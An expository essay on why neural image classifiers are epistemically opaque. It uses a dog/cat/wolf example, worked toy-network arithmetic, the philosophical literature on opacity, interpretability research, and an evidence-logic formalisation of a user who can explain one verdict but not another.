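# Opaque image classifiers: knowing some verdicts without knowing how others are reached

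## What can a user know about an image classifier without knowing how it decides?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The list may have a thousand labels or only two, such as "dog" and "not a dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from a training procedure rather than a programmer's choices. Anyone can see the picture and the label, but the steps between them are much harder to follow, so people call such programs black boxes. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to a person who lacks knowledge, or good grounds for belief, about parts of it that matter to its result.

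*A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) describes a user who gives a dog classifier a photograph of a cat. The program compares the animal with its training photographs on the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. The cat's head matches a dog's but its nose and whiskers do not, so the program labels it "not a dog". The user has evidence for all of this and can explain how the program got from the photograph to the label. But even if everything she believes about the cat is right, she can't work out how the program would classify a photograph of a wolf. A wolf's nose is much closer to a dog's than a cat's is, and she doesn't know how close it must be to count as a match, or what happens when two features match and the third doesn't.

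The list of features is a simplification. (Petrolo and colleagues call the features "parameters", which in machine learning usually means the numbers that training adjusts.) Nobody writes a list of noses and whiskers into a real network, and whether anything in the network corresponds to such a list is a separate, difficult question. But the user's problem doesn't depend on this simplification. She knows one verdict, meaning the label the classifier gave, correct or not. She also has an account of how the classifier reached that verdict, but the account doesn't apply to the next picture.

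### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for brightness, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that assigns exactly one label to every possible input grid, including pictures nobody will ever take.

A network small enough to work by hand shows what kind of function this is. Suppose that a picture has only two pixels, x1 and x2, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3. The network first computes two intermediate values:

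h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) = max(0, 0.5) = 0.5

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) = max(0, 0.1) = 0.1

It then combines them into a score:

score = 2·h1 − h2 = 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9

The classifier labels a picture "dog" if its score exceeds 0.2, so it labels this one "dog". A picture with x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.9 has h1 = 0, h2 = 0.3 and a score of −0.3, so the classifier labels it "not a dog".

Both h1 and h2 are artificial neurons. Each multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results (h2 also adds a constant), and outputs the sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The 2 and the −1 in the score are also weights. Real networks have many layers of such neurons, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. According to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024), a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

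Training sets the weights, using a collection of pictures that people have already labelled. If the picture above is labelled "not a dog", its score of 0.9 is too high, and the training procedure changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the score, in proportion to how much that weight affects it. Changing the weight on h1 affects the score five times as much as changing the weight on h2 by the same amount, because h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0.1. So a small step might take the first weight from 2 to 1.9 and the second from −1 to −1.02, which lowers the score to 0.848. The procedure adjusts the weights inside h1 and h2 in the same way, and repeats these steps over the whole collection many times. No one decides that a weight should be 1.9, or has any reason for that value except that the errors got smaller.

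A network that does well on its training pictures may be relying on accidental features of those pictures. Developers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training, run the finished network on them and count how often its verdict matches the label. This is a held-out test, and its results are the classifier's test record. A record of 950 matches in 1,000 is useful, but it doesn't show how the network reached any of those verdicts.

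A test of a classifier's accuracy is also only as reliable as its labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had annotators recheck 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, the collection that researchers most often use for such tests. For 9.6% of the photographs, the original label was not among those the annotators chose, and for another 4.3%, no label on ImageNet's list fitted. Well over a third showed several things from the list. Because of bad labels, a test therefore marks some correct verdicts as wrong and some wrong verdicts as correct.

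In 2026 a dog classifier could be a dedicated network trained for the task or a general vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts images. *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (Perkins, Squires and colleagues, 2026) lists the main designs for dedicated networks: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and networks first trained on unlabelled or captioned pictures. On their corrected labels, Kisel and colleagues measured 90.0% accuracy for the best dedicated network and 82.4% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) reports results for a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given pictures of single objects from four collections of closely similar classes, it named 80 to 100% correctly, while small classifiers trained on a handful of examples correctly named 24 to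 73% of the objects they found. On a collection of cell images, given only the class names, Claude did hardly better than chance. Each query took one to three seconds and cost up to 2.7 cents, while a small dedicated network took 6.4 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

With a general model, it is less clear which inputs determine the label. The model writes free text, and another step must turn that text into a label. Kisel and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was prompted to choose from ImageNet's thousand names, 5.3% of its answers were not on the list. Its accuracy also changed with the number of pictures sent together and their order. So the verdict on the wolf could depend on the wording of the question and on which other animals were in the batch. In an ordinary dedicated network, the pixels alone determine the verdict, so that is the simpler case to keep in mind for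 the cat and the wolf.

### Running the classifier, predicting it, judging it

Petrolo and colleagues say the user lacks evidence for "evaluating another image of a wolf", by which they mean evidence about how the process would handle the image. But "evaluate" can mean at least three things in this area.

A person can *execute* the classifier by uploading a photograph of a wolf and reading the result, "dog" or "not a dog". This takes no understanding. Working through a network's sums with pencil and paper is also execution, only slower.

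She can try to *predict* the verdict by working out what the classifier would return without running it. For the toy network, this takes a little algebra. If x1 is no greater than x2, then h1 is 0, the score cannot rise above 0, and the label is always "not a dog". If x1 is greater and the two pixels sum to at most 1, the score is 2·(x1 − x2), so the label is "dog" whenever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.1. If x1 is greater and they sum to more than 1, the score is x1 − 3·x2 + 1, so the label is "dog" whenever x1 exceeds 3·x2 − 0.8. Roughly, "dog" means that the first pixel is clearly brighter than the second, and the difference has to be larger in brighter pictures. Someone who has this rule can predict the label of any two-pixel picture, including ones no one has put through the network, but the user of the dog classifier has no such rule for wolves.

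She might still guess that the verdict will be "not a dog", because a wolf isn't a dog and classifiers are mostly right. That guess relies on the classifier's general reputation and her own knowledge of animals, not on any knowledge of how this classifier works. It is also least reliable where she needs it, on an animal that looks like a dog. Even if the guess turns out right, that alone doesn't mean she knew. Petrolo and colleagues define opacity in terms of the user's justification because, as the philosopher Edmund Gettier pointed out, a true belief may be true by luck.

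Finally, she can *assess* the verdict, which means judging whether it is correct. To do this, she needs to know what is in the picture and what the label is supposed to cover. If she recognises the wolf, she can assess the verdict without knowing anything about the network. But suppose the photograph comes from a trail camera at dusk, and she can't tell whether the animal is a wolf or a husky. She runs the classifier, and it returns "dog". She had no way to predict that verdict and has no way to assess it. Running the classifier again won't help, because it will return "dog" again.

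A user may therefore know only some of three things: the classifier's verdict, whether it is correct, and how the classifier reached it. With the cat, she knows all three. When she runs the classifier on a wolf that she recognises, she knows the verdict and that it is correct, but not how the classifier reached it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, give a similar example from face recognition, in which a user knows that two faces are the same but the network's output is that they differ. She can tell that the output is wrong without knowing where the network went wrong. With the toy network, she can follow every step from 0.8 and 0.3 to "dog", but she cannot know whether the verdict is correct, because nobody could say whether two grey squares are a picture of a dog.

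### Two definitions of opacity

Most of this literature starts from a definition written for computer simulations, such as climate models, before the current wave of neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The wolf classification seems to fit this definition, because the user doesn't know which features of the photograph count or how they combine, and these are surely relevant elements.

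For Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that this isn't enough and that the definition risks a dilemma, which also applies to the wolf. If we divide the process into large steps, the user may know all of them (pixels went in, the network did its calculations, a label came out), and then nothing is opaque. If we divide it into single multiplications, she knows almost none of them, but it is doubtful that any one multiplication matters to her. The story about the cat is satisfying because its elements, a nose and some whiskers, are of a middling size that suits people, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a process has elements of that size.

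*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) makes the definition more exact by treating the process as a justification, like an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she lacks access to "all of the steps of the justification" or cannot survey them. The paper's wording joins the two conditions with "and", but its explanation treats either failure as enough. A person can survey a justification if it has finite length and she can check it in finite time. Beisbart takes this to mean that a process is opaque if its correctness cannot be checked by hand.

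When a classifier labels a photograph a wolf, the premises are the pixel values and the weights, the steps are the sums, and the conclusion is the verdict. A user who reaches the classifier through a web page cannot see the steps. A user who has downloaded the network can see them, but working through them by hand takes a long time. If the network has a million weights and uses each only once, a person doing one multiplication a second without stopping needs more than eleven days for a single photograph. With a trillion weights, the same work takes about 32,000 years.

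If she checked every calculation anyway, she would establish that this network returns "dog" for these pixels. That would not show that the animal is a dog, and it would not obviously help with the next photograph of a wolf, whose pixels are all different. Beisbart makes the corresponding point that checking a simulation's computation shows that the outcome follows from the model and its inputs, but not whether the model fits the world. Durán and Formanek's definition precisely captures one real obstacle, the number of steps. But the user's original complaint also seems to be that she lacks a short account that makes sense of the verdict, like the one she had for the cat, and a million correct multiplications would not give her one. Beisbart concludes that the definition is too narrow and would rather call a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its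 outcomes arise.

Both definitions rightly mention a person and a time. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and notes that a system can be opaque to its user but not to its programmer. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, likewise allow for opacity that arises only for some users. What a person already knows also changes how many steps she has to check. In Durán and Formanek's example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, someone who knows how it works may take its result as one step, while a beginner would have to work through its internal steps. Humphreys similarly observes that a step in a mathematical proof can be essential to the justification for one reader and too trivial to mention for another. Beisbart suggests that people who call neural networks opaque without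 saying to whom can be taken to mean opaque to a person of average abilities.

A process can stop being opaque to someone as she learns more about it. The toy network is opaque to a reader who has seen only its two verdicts, but not once she has the formulas and has done the algebra. If the dog classifier's user runs it on the wolf, she learns that verdict but understands the process no better than before. Humphreys uses a stronger term, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person could never know, given her nature. Durán and Formanek read "could never" in a common-sense way, as what human beings cannot do with finite time, space and mental capacity. By that standard, a computation of a trillion multiplications is essentially opaque to everyone if the multiplications are its relevant elements.

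## Why does access to the whole network not reveal how it decides?

Suppose the user of the dog classifier has the whole network: the file with all the weights, the code that runs it, and a computer that shows her every intermediate value. She still can't tell how the network would classify a photograph of a wolf without running it on one.

Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that in one sense such a network isn't opaque at all, because every step of its arithmetic is explicit and could in theory be printed out. He contrasts this with a doctor who, by chance, has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. If she diagnoses it in the next patient with bushy eyebrows, she may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and there is no printout to consult. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, likewise calls networks "fully transparent"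 in a mathematical sense, but adds that people generally can't interpret the mathematics in terms of what the network is about, which here would be animals.

Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can remain opaque to someone who has the printout. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. Because inference-opacity concerns the network's outputs in general, the network may still be inference-opaque to the user even if she can say why it classified the cat as "not a dog".

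Creel explains in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that following a program's path for one input isn't enough to make the program transparent, because some inputs take an easy path. If it were enough, a program would count as transparent as soon as someone could follow the path that leads straight to an error message, and its transparency would depend on luck. The cat may be one of these easy inputs.

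### Secrecy, skill and size

Access matters in many cases, because companies often keep their networks private. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity, which come from deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the user's lack of technical skill, and the nature and scale of machine learning. A user who reaches the dog classifier through a web page may face all three. Publishing the file removes the first and a programming course removes the second, but the third remains, so the user still can't tell how the classifier reaches its verdict on the wolf.

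In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine group all of these causes as access opacity, because each can keep a person from finding the relevant elements of a system and working out what they do. In their sense, a person has access to an element only if she knows where it is and what role it plays in the whole, so having the file isn't enough. They apply the idea separately to the training data, the training procedure and the finished model, so the user might know everything about the procedure and nothing about which animals were in the training pictures.

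To find out what makes a network inference-opaque, Søgaard takes models that people find easy to follow, adds one suspect property at a time, and checks whether the result becomes opaque. One of his starting models is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. This rule is nonlinear, because adding a fixed score for colour to a fixed score for shape can't reproduce it. Yet anyone can follow it, so nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque. A tree with a million nested questions is opaque, although each question is as simple as before. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque. He has found no small inference-opaque models in the literature, though he grants that he hasn't proved size is the only source of inference-opacity.

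Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives linearity a larger role. As Duede and Søgaard present his view, a model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible if a person can inspect its parts and how they relate, and fathomable if a person can understand the whole at once. On this view, a large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is neither. Søgaard objects that a rule can be nonlinear and very simple. His example is a rule that returns "confident" if a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. Zerilli would have to call this rule unintelligible, even though it is easy to apply.

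The objection shows that people can understand some nonlinear models, but linearity would still help the user with the wolf. Suppose the dog classifier only multiplied each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by a weight and added the products. Nobody could take in that many weights, but raising a given number by 0.1 would change the score by the same amount in every photograph. Whatever the user learned about that number's effect from the photograph of the cat would therefore also hold for the wolf.

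In a network whose neurons output 0 below a threshold, the effect of a pixel depends on which neurons are off (at 0), and that differs between pictures. This is why even the toy network's rule had several cases. Two neurons can be on or off in four combinations, and a hundred neurons in 2^100, or about 10^30, though many of these may never occur. For each combination, the network reduces to one linear formula. If the wolf picture switches on a different set of neurons from the cat picture, the formula the user worked out for the cat doesn't apply to the wolf. So her difficulty comes from size and nonlinearity together, even if Søgaard is right that size alone is enough to defeat a reader.

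### The missing rule

Creel divides knowledge of a program in another way. Functional transparency means knowing the program's algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel gives the example of telescopes on balloons, where cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the measurements. With the dog classifier, a web page might shrink the wolf photograph before passing it to the network, and a user who had studied only the network wouldn't notice.

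With the file and her own computer, the user can learn quite a lot about the network's structure and about each run. Creel says that someone with the weights could predict how the network would classify a new image by tracing the responses of thousands of neurons, which in the terms used here is executing the network. Creel agrees that the user would still lack functional transparency. The user would know the algorithm that trained the network, but not the algorithm that training produced or how much each neuron contributed to the verdict.

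Duede argues that if nobody knows which algorithm the network carries out, nobody can know how the weights realise it, so structural transparency is missing too. Creel, by contrast, treats her three forms of transparency as independent, and allows that for smaller networks it is possible, in a sense, to know how the code realises the algorithm. Much of this disagreement depends on what "the algorithm" means. The user has the algorithm if it is the list of sums, but not if it is a set of rules such as "a nose counts as a match above a certain length", and the network may not contain any such rules.

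Facchini and Termine use the term semantic opacity for the difficulty of attaching meanings to what a system stores and does. It has two forms. Content opacity means a person can't tell what the stored values stand for, and inferential opacity means she can't make sense of the steps as reasoning. In a program of written rules, the term "nose length" refers to noses, but a weight in a network has no standard interpretation, because it has its value only because that value kept the errors low.

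They also criticize Burrell and Creel for looking mainly at the inside of the system, and they add link opacity, which arises when a model provides too little information about the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. A zoologist who wants to know why wolves and dogs look different could find even a short, readable dog classifier opaque in this way, because it would give her correlations but not causes. It would not be opaque to a user who only wants to know what label the wolf will get.

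The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between how a network learns and what it has learned, but Greif and Søgaard describe the first half differently. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes it to concern how a model operates. Søgaard quotes Boge defining it as the way a network changes its function in response to data, which is training. By that definition, the problem with the wolf belongs to the second half, because the user doesn't know which regularity in the training pictures the network now relies on. Boge holds that this kind of opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts that deep networks have any unique kind of opacity, since people make similar complaints about other large learned models.

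### Does it help to watch the network learn?

If a finished network is hard to read, studying how it was trained might help explain it. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, see nothing mysterious in how people train networks. The procedure is public, and students in a first course often have to program it themselves. But Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that a researcher may have the procedure, the data and the code and still not understand how the network learns. They call this learning opacity.

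A person can have access to the whole network and still not know how it decides, because a person can know a rule without knowing where it leads. Stein and Raidl give an example from population biology. The rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by 1 minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. After ten rounds, 0.51 becomes 0.530, while 0.52 becomes 0.996. The rule is easy to learn, but it is very hard to guess the tenth value without working through the first nine.

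Training starts from random weights, and its outcome depends on how the developer draws them. Stein and Raidl cite one experiment in which training converged with one method of drawing the weights but not with another that differed in a single setting. In another experiment, the choice of method changed the error on test data by up to 12%.

Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. That effect also depends on the other weights' current values, so changing one weight can alter the next change to all the others.

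The network's decisions also depend on its training pictures, sometimes in ways that nobody can see. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017), who made an invisible change to one training image. After retraining, the network gave different predictions for 16 of 30 test images. A developer could not have anticipated such an effect in the dog classifier, even by looking carefully through its training pictures.

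Søgaard attributes training-opacity more narrowly to a missing record. Networks learn from small batches of data in a random order that affects the final weights, and developers usually don't save that order. He says a complete record would make the training history accessible. But he estimates that someone would have to summarise at least m·n² interactions for m batches and n weights. With a million of each, that is 10^18, so in practice she would have the same problem with the record as with the printout.

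Stein and Raidl go further and conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning, not from limited access or limited minds. They make a good case about access. Their claim about minds is harder to reconcile with their own argument, much of which rests on researchers being unable to predict the broad effects of their choices without running the training. Whether someone can make such predictions depends partly on her abilities.

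Even a full understanding of the training would only indirectly help explain the verdict on the wolf. Søgaard points out that a network's random initial weights could, with a tiny probability, exactly match the weights another network reached through training. The two networks would give the same verdict on every picture and be equally hard to read, although one had never been trained. Stein and Raidl nevertheless expect that a better understanding of learning would make finished networks easier to analyse, since training produces them.

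### What the layers compute

The layers of real image networks are more specialised than the neurons of the toy network. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides over the picture. At each position the layer multiplies the kernel's weights by the values beneath them and adds the products. These sums form a new grid called a feature map (Ratti, 2026, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*).

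A kernel with three rows, each consisting of −1, 0 and 1, gives high values at vertical edges that are brighter on the right. On a patch whose left column is 0.2 throughout and whose right column is 0.9, the sum is 3·(0.9 − 0.2) = 2.1. On an evenly grey patch, it is 0. The next layer applies its own kernels to the feature maps of the first, and after several layers each value depends on a large part of the picture. One sentence is enough to describe the first kernel, but a kernel in a later layer may combine hundreds of feature maps, and a person would have to describe all of those before describing the kernel in the same way.

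A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An attention layer then mixes information between the patches. For a given patch, it computes a score for every patch in the picture. It turns the scores into shares by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the patches contributed the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the result would be their weighted average, about 0.66.

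The scores come from multiplying the patches' lists by learned weights and comparing the results. These weights are the same for every photograph, but the shares vary. The nose patch may contribute a lot to the ear patch in the photograph of the cat and hardly anything in the photograph of the wolf.

Computing one verdict takes too many steps for a person to work through by hand. The standard "base" vision transformer cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It converts each patch into a list of 768 numbers and adds one more list of the same length, from which it later computes the verdict. Each of the network's twelve blocks has about 7.1 million weights. Applying a block's weights to all 197 lists takes 1.39 billion multiplications, and computing the attention scores and averages takes another 60 million. Including the initial conversion of the patches,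 the total is about 17.6 billion multiplications. A person doing one per second without a break would need more than 550 years.

That is a small network by current standards. In 2025 Meta released DINOv3, a vision transformer that others can turn into a classifier by adding a final layer. Its largest version has nearly seven billion weights and performs more than a trillion multiplications to process the same photograph.

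### Why the features need not be whiskers

Before networks learned features from pixels, people often designed the features themselves. In Ratti's example from psychiatry, a psychiatrist helps choose quantities, such as the thickness of the cortex, that the team then measures in brain scans. If someone had built the dog classifier this way, with a measurement for whiskers, the story about the cat would be true by design.

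A convolutional network forms its features during training, which changes them only according to how they affect the network's errors. Nothing in this process favours features that people have words for. If most of the dogs in the training pictures wore collars, a feature that responded to collars would reduce the errors just as one that responded to muzzles would. Ratti calls mistakes of this kind shortcuts, and mentions a network that might separate cancer images from others using non-medical information left in the image.

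Greif gives a more general reason to expect no match. In an ordinary scientific model, people choose the parts because they expect those parts to resemble something in the world. But the basic operations of a computer model, such as multiplication, are the same whatever the model is about, so a multiplication in a dog classifier doesn't stand for a dog's nose. If anything in the network stands for the nose, it has to be some larger pattern of values, and nothing in the file marks where such a pattern begins or ends.

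A neuron's position in its layer reveals little about how the network decides. Developers can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing any verdict, and ten neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Søgaard uses this kind of reordering to show how hard it can be to tell whether two networks compute the same function.

He doesn't think unnamed features are a problem in themselves, though. People work comfortably with compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density, and a hidden value that combines two inputs is no harder to understand. The difficulty begins when a value combines too many inputs. This seems right, but besides understanding a feature, the user of the dog classifier has to recognise it in a photograph of a wolf and judge how strongly it is present.

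### Attempts to read the mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do and how they combine. Their best-known early work on images concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) collected the pictures a neuron responded to most strongly, generated artificial pictures that made it respond even more, and read the weights that connected it to other neurons.

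"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports that some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing left and others to dog heads facing right. Each group suppresses the other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. So a network can contain something close to "head shape" even though nobody put it there. But another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats, and elsewhere in the network, information about cars was spread over neurons that mostly responded to dogs. A user who labelled those neurons "dog" would be wrong about part of what they do.

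Such explanations have covered little of the network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed how InceptionV1 detects curved edges. The mechanism has more than 50,000 weights, around 1% of the network's total. They described it in a few sentences and tested the description by writing a replacement for the mechanism by hand. Their work explains how the network detects curves, but not how it gets from curves to a verdict such as "dog".

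Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for better units to study. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few entries from a long list, then tries to rebuild the original values from them. Researchers hope each entry will stand for one recognisable thing.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried this on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. To test an entry, they changed its value and measured whether the model's output changed in a specific way. This worked for 10 to 15% of the neurons and entries, but the autoencoders still provided thousands more usable units than the original network. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point to another weakness: retraining the autoencoder on similar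 data can produce a very different list. That makes it hard to claim that either list contains the features the network really relies on.

Describing thousands of units by hand takes a long time, so some researchers use another model to do it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that guesses what a neuron responds to, generates pictures to test the guess, and revises it. Its descriptions often predicted a neuron's responses about as well as those written by human experts. But the system could fail to correct a wrong first guess, so a person still had to check its work.

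Suppose all of this had succeeded, and the user had a correct one-line description of every feature in the dog classifier. To use the descriptions on the wolf, she would need to know how strongly each feature responds to the photograph. She could find out by running the network, but that would also give her the verdict, and the descriptions would only help her explain it afterwards. To predict the verdict without running the network, she would have to estimate thousands of responses by eye and combine them correctly. A feature called "dog head" would probably respond to a wolf to some extent, but she couldn't tell from the name how much, just as she couldn't with the wolf's nose.

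She could look for a shorter description instead. Søgaard compares this to summarising a book, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. He proposes to choose the smaller model that minimises this sum:

(total disagreement with the original network) + λ·(number of weights in the smaller model)

The number λ sets how much brevity matters. Søgaard notes that researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of 20 weights with only a small loss in performance. Doing that to the base vision transformer, which has about 86 million weights, would still leave more than four million. A much smaller model might be readable, but the sum measures its disagreement with the network only on the pictures used for the comparison. If none of them showed a wolf, the small model could match the network on all of them and still label a wolf differently.

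Realistically, the user might obtain only partial knowledge. If interpretability research showed that a feature responding to grass usually raises the score for "dog", she could expect the same wolf to score higher for "dog" on a lawn than in snow. She still couldn't say whether either score would be high enough for the network to label the wolf "dog".

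## How does evidence logic describe a user who can account for the cat but not the wolf?

The user of the dog classifier knows enough about its process to explain its verdict on the cat, but not its verdict on the wolf. Evidence logic is a formal language for describing what a person knows, what she believes and what she merely has some evidence for. Kubyshkina and Petrolo, later joined by Giuseppe Primiero, use it to define opacity.

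The definition of opacity used here builds on Humphreys's, on which a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know all its relevant elements. An algorithm applies a procedure to an input to produce an output, so these three are taken as its relevant elements. An algorithm is opaque to a person at a given time if she lacks justification for at least one of them.

In their example, a user of the face-recognition network may not know which pictures its developers trained it on, which is a gap in the input. She may not know what its hidden layers do (for instance, what a convolution is), which is a gap in the procedure. If she knows that its answer about two faces is wrong, the gap is in the output.

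### Worlds, evidence and belief

Evidence logic comes from *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011), and *Evidence Logic* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit) works out several variants. It records each piece of evidence as a set of possibilities, which is a compromise between two other kinds of model. As *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013) explains, a model that records only which possibilities a person still considers open loses how she got there. A model could instead record every sentence she has learned and where she learned it, but that is a lot of detail.

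Suppose a web page runs one of three versions of the dog classifier, and the user doesn't know which. Call the three possibilities w, u and v, where w is the actual one. Each is a world, meaning a complete way things might be, and each contains a different classifier compatible with what she knows.

If an engineer tells the user that the page runs w or u, the user gains the evidence set {w, u}. If a second engineer says it runs w or v, the user gains {w, v}. The user also has the trivial set {w, u, v}, which rules nothing out. No evidence set is empty, because no single piece of evidence rules out every possibility. But a set can leave out the actual world, since engineers can be wrong, and the user needn't know which of them to trust. Two sets can also share no members, as when one engineer says u and the other says v.

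A scenario is a collection of her evidence sets in which any finite number of sets share a world, and to which she can't add another set without losing that property. If her evidence sets are {w, u}, {w, v} and the trivial set, the only scenario contains all three, and w is the only world they share. If they are {u}, {v} and the trivial set, there are two scenarios, because {u} and {v} share no world.

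The logic then has three operators:

- Kφ, "she knows φ", holds if φ is true in every world.
- □φ, "she has evidence for φ", holds if φ is true throughout at least one of her evidence sets.
- Bφ, "she believes φ", holds if, for every scenario, φ is true in every world that all its sets share.

A user can have evidence for something without believing it. If one engineer says that the page runs u and the other says v, she has evidence for u, but she doesn't believe it, because the other scenario points to v. She can also believe something that neither engineer's statement shows by itself. If they say "w or u" and "w or v", she believes that the page runs w.

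The symbol ¬ means "not". So ¬K¬φ means that she hasn't ruled φ out, and ¬B¬φ means that she doesn't disbelieve it.

### Two versions of the definition

In the 2022 version, the input, the procedure and the output each get a single letter. The algorithm is opaque to the user if at least one of these holds:

¬K(input), ¬□(procedure), ¬B(output)

One of Kubyshkina and Petrolo's models has four worlds. The user has two evidence sets, one with all four worlds and one with three. The input and the output are present in every world, but the procedure is present in only one. Both evidence sets contain worlds without the procedure, so she has no evidence for it. The algorithm is opaque to her even though she knows the input and believes the output.

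This version cannot describe a user who can account for the cat but not the wolf. She either has evidence for the procedure or she doesn't, and nothing connects that evidence to a particular picture. Petrolo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also call the earlier treatment of input and output too idealised. Their 2023 version can refer to individual pictures and their features, and can express claims about all pictures, using ∀x for "for every picture x".

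Their formulas are long, so two abbreviations help. Let F(x) be the correct description of picture x in terms of the classifier's three features. For the cat, F says that the head matches a dog's and that the nose and whiskers don't. Let R(x) say that the process takes x, with those features, to its label. The classifier is transparent to the user if these three conditions hold:

Input: ¬K¬F(a), for every picture a that she enters

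Procedure: ∀x □R(x)

Output: ¬B¬R(a), for every picture a that she enters

| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | She knows the input. | She hasn't ruled out the correct description of any picture she enters. |
| Procedure | She has evidence for the procedure. | For every picture, she has evidence of how the process gets from it to a label. |
| Output | She believes the output. | She doesn't disbelieve the result for any picture she enters. |

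The conditions for input and output are now much weaker. In 2022 the input had to be present in every world, but now its description only has to be true in one. The meaning of "input" has also changed. In the face-recognition example, a gap in the input meant not knowing the training pictures. In the later paper, the input is the pictures the user wants classified, and the training pictures are part of the procedure.

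### The models for the cat and the wolf

Petrolo and colleagues first describe a user to whom the dog classifier is transparent. Their model has two worlds, w and w′, and two pictures, the cat and a second picture, b. The user's evidence sets are {w, w′} and {w′}. At w′ the cat matches on the head alone, b matches on all three features, and R is true of both.

She meets the input condition because the correct description of the cat is true at w′, so she hasn't ruled it out. She meets the procedure condition because R(cat) and R(b) are both true throughout {w′}. She also meets the output condition. Her two evidence sets form a single scenario whose only shared world is w′, and R(cat) is true there, so she doesn't disbelieve it.

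R also includes the target T, "is a dog", which is oddly true of both pictures at w′, even the cat. Perhaps T only names the question the classifier is answering, since Petrolo and colleagues say the process evaluates pictures "with respect to the target". But then R wouldn't record the verdict. Writing "not T" for pictures that the classifier labels "not a dog" would easily fix this, and the abbreviation R(x) already assumes that change.

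In the model for the opaque classifier, the evidence sets are the same, but b is now a photograph of a wolf, and at w′ R is true of the cat and false of the wolf. So {w′} is evidence for R(cat), but neither set is evidence for R(wolf), and the procedure condition fails. (The cat's features also change between the two models. In the second, its nose and whiskers match and its head doesn't. This makes no difference to the argument.) The user's position is:

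□R(cat) and ¬□R(wolf)

This line is more informative than the word "opaque", which would apply equally to someone who couldn't explain either picture.

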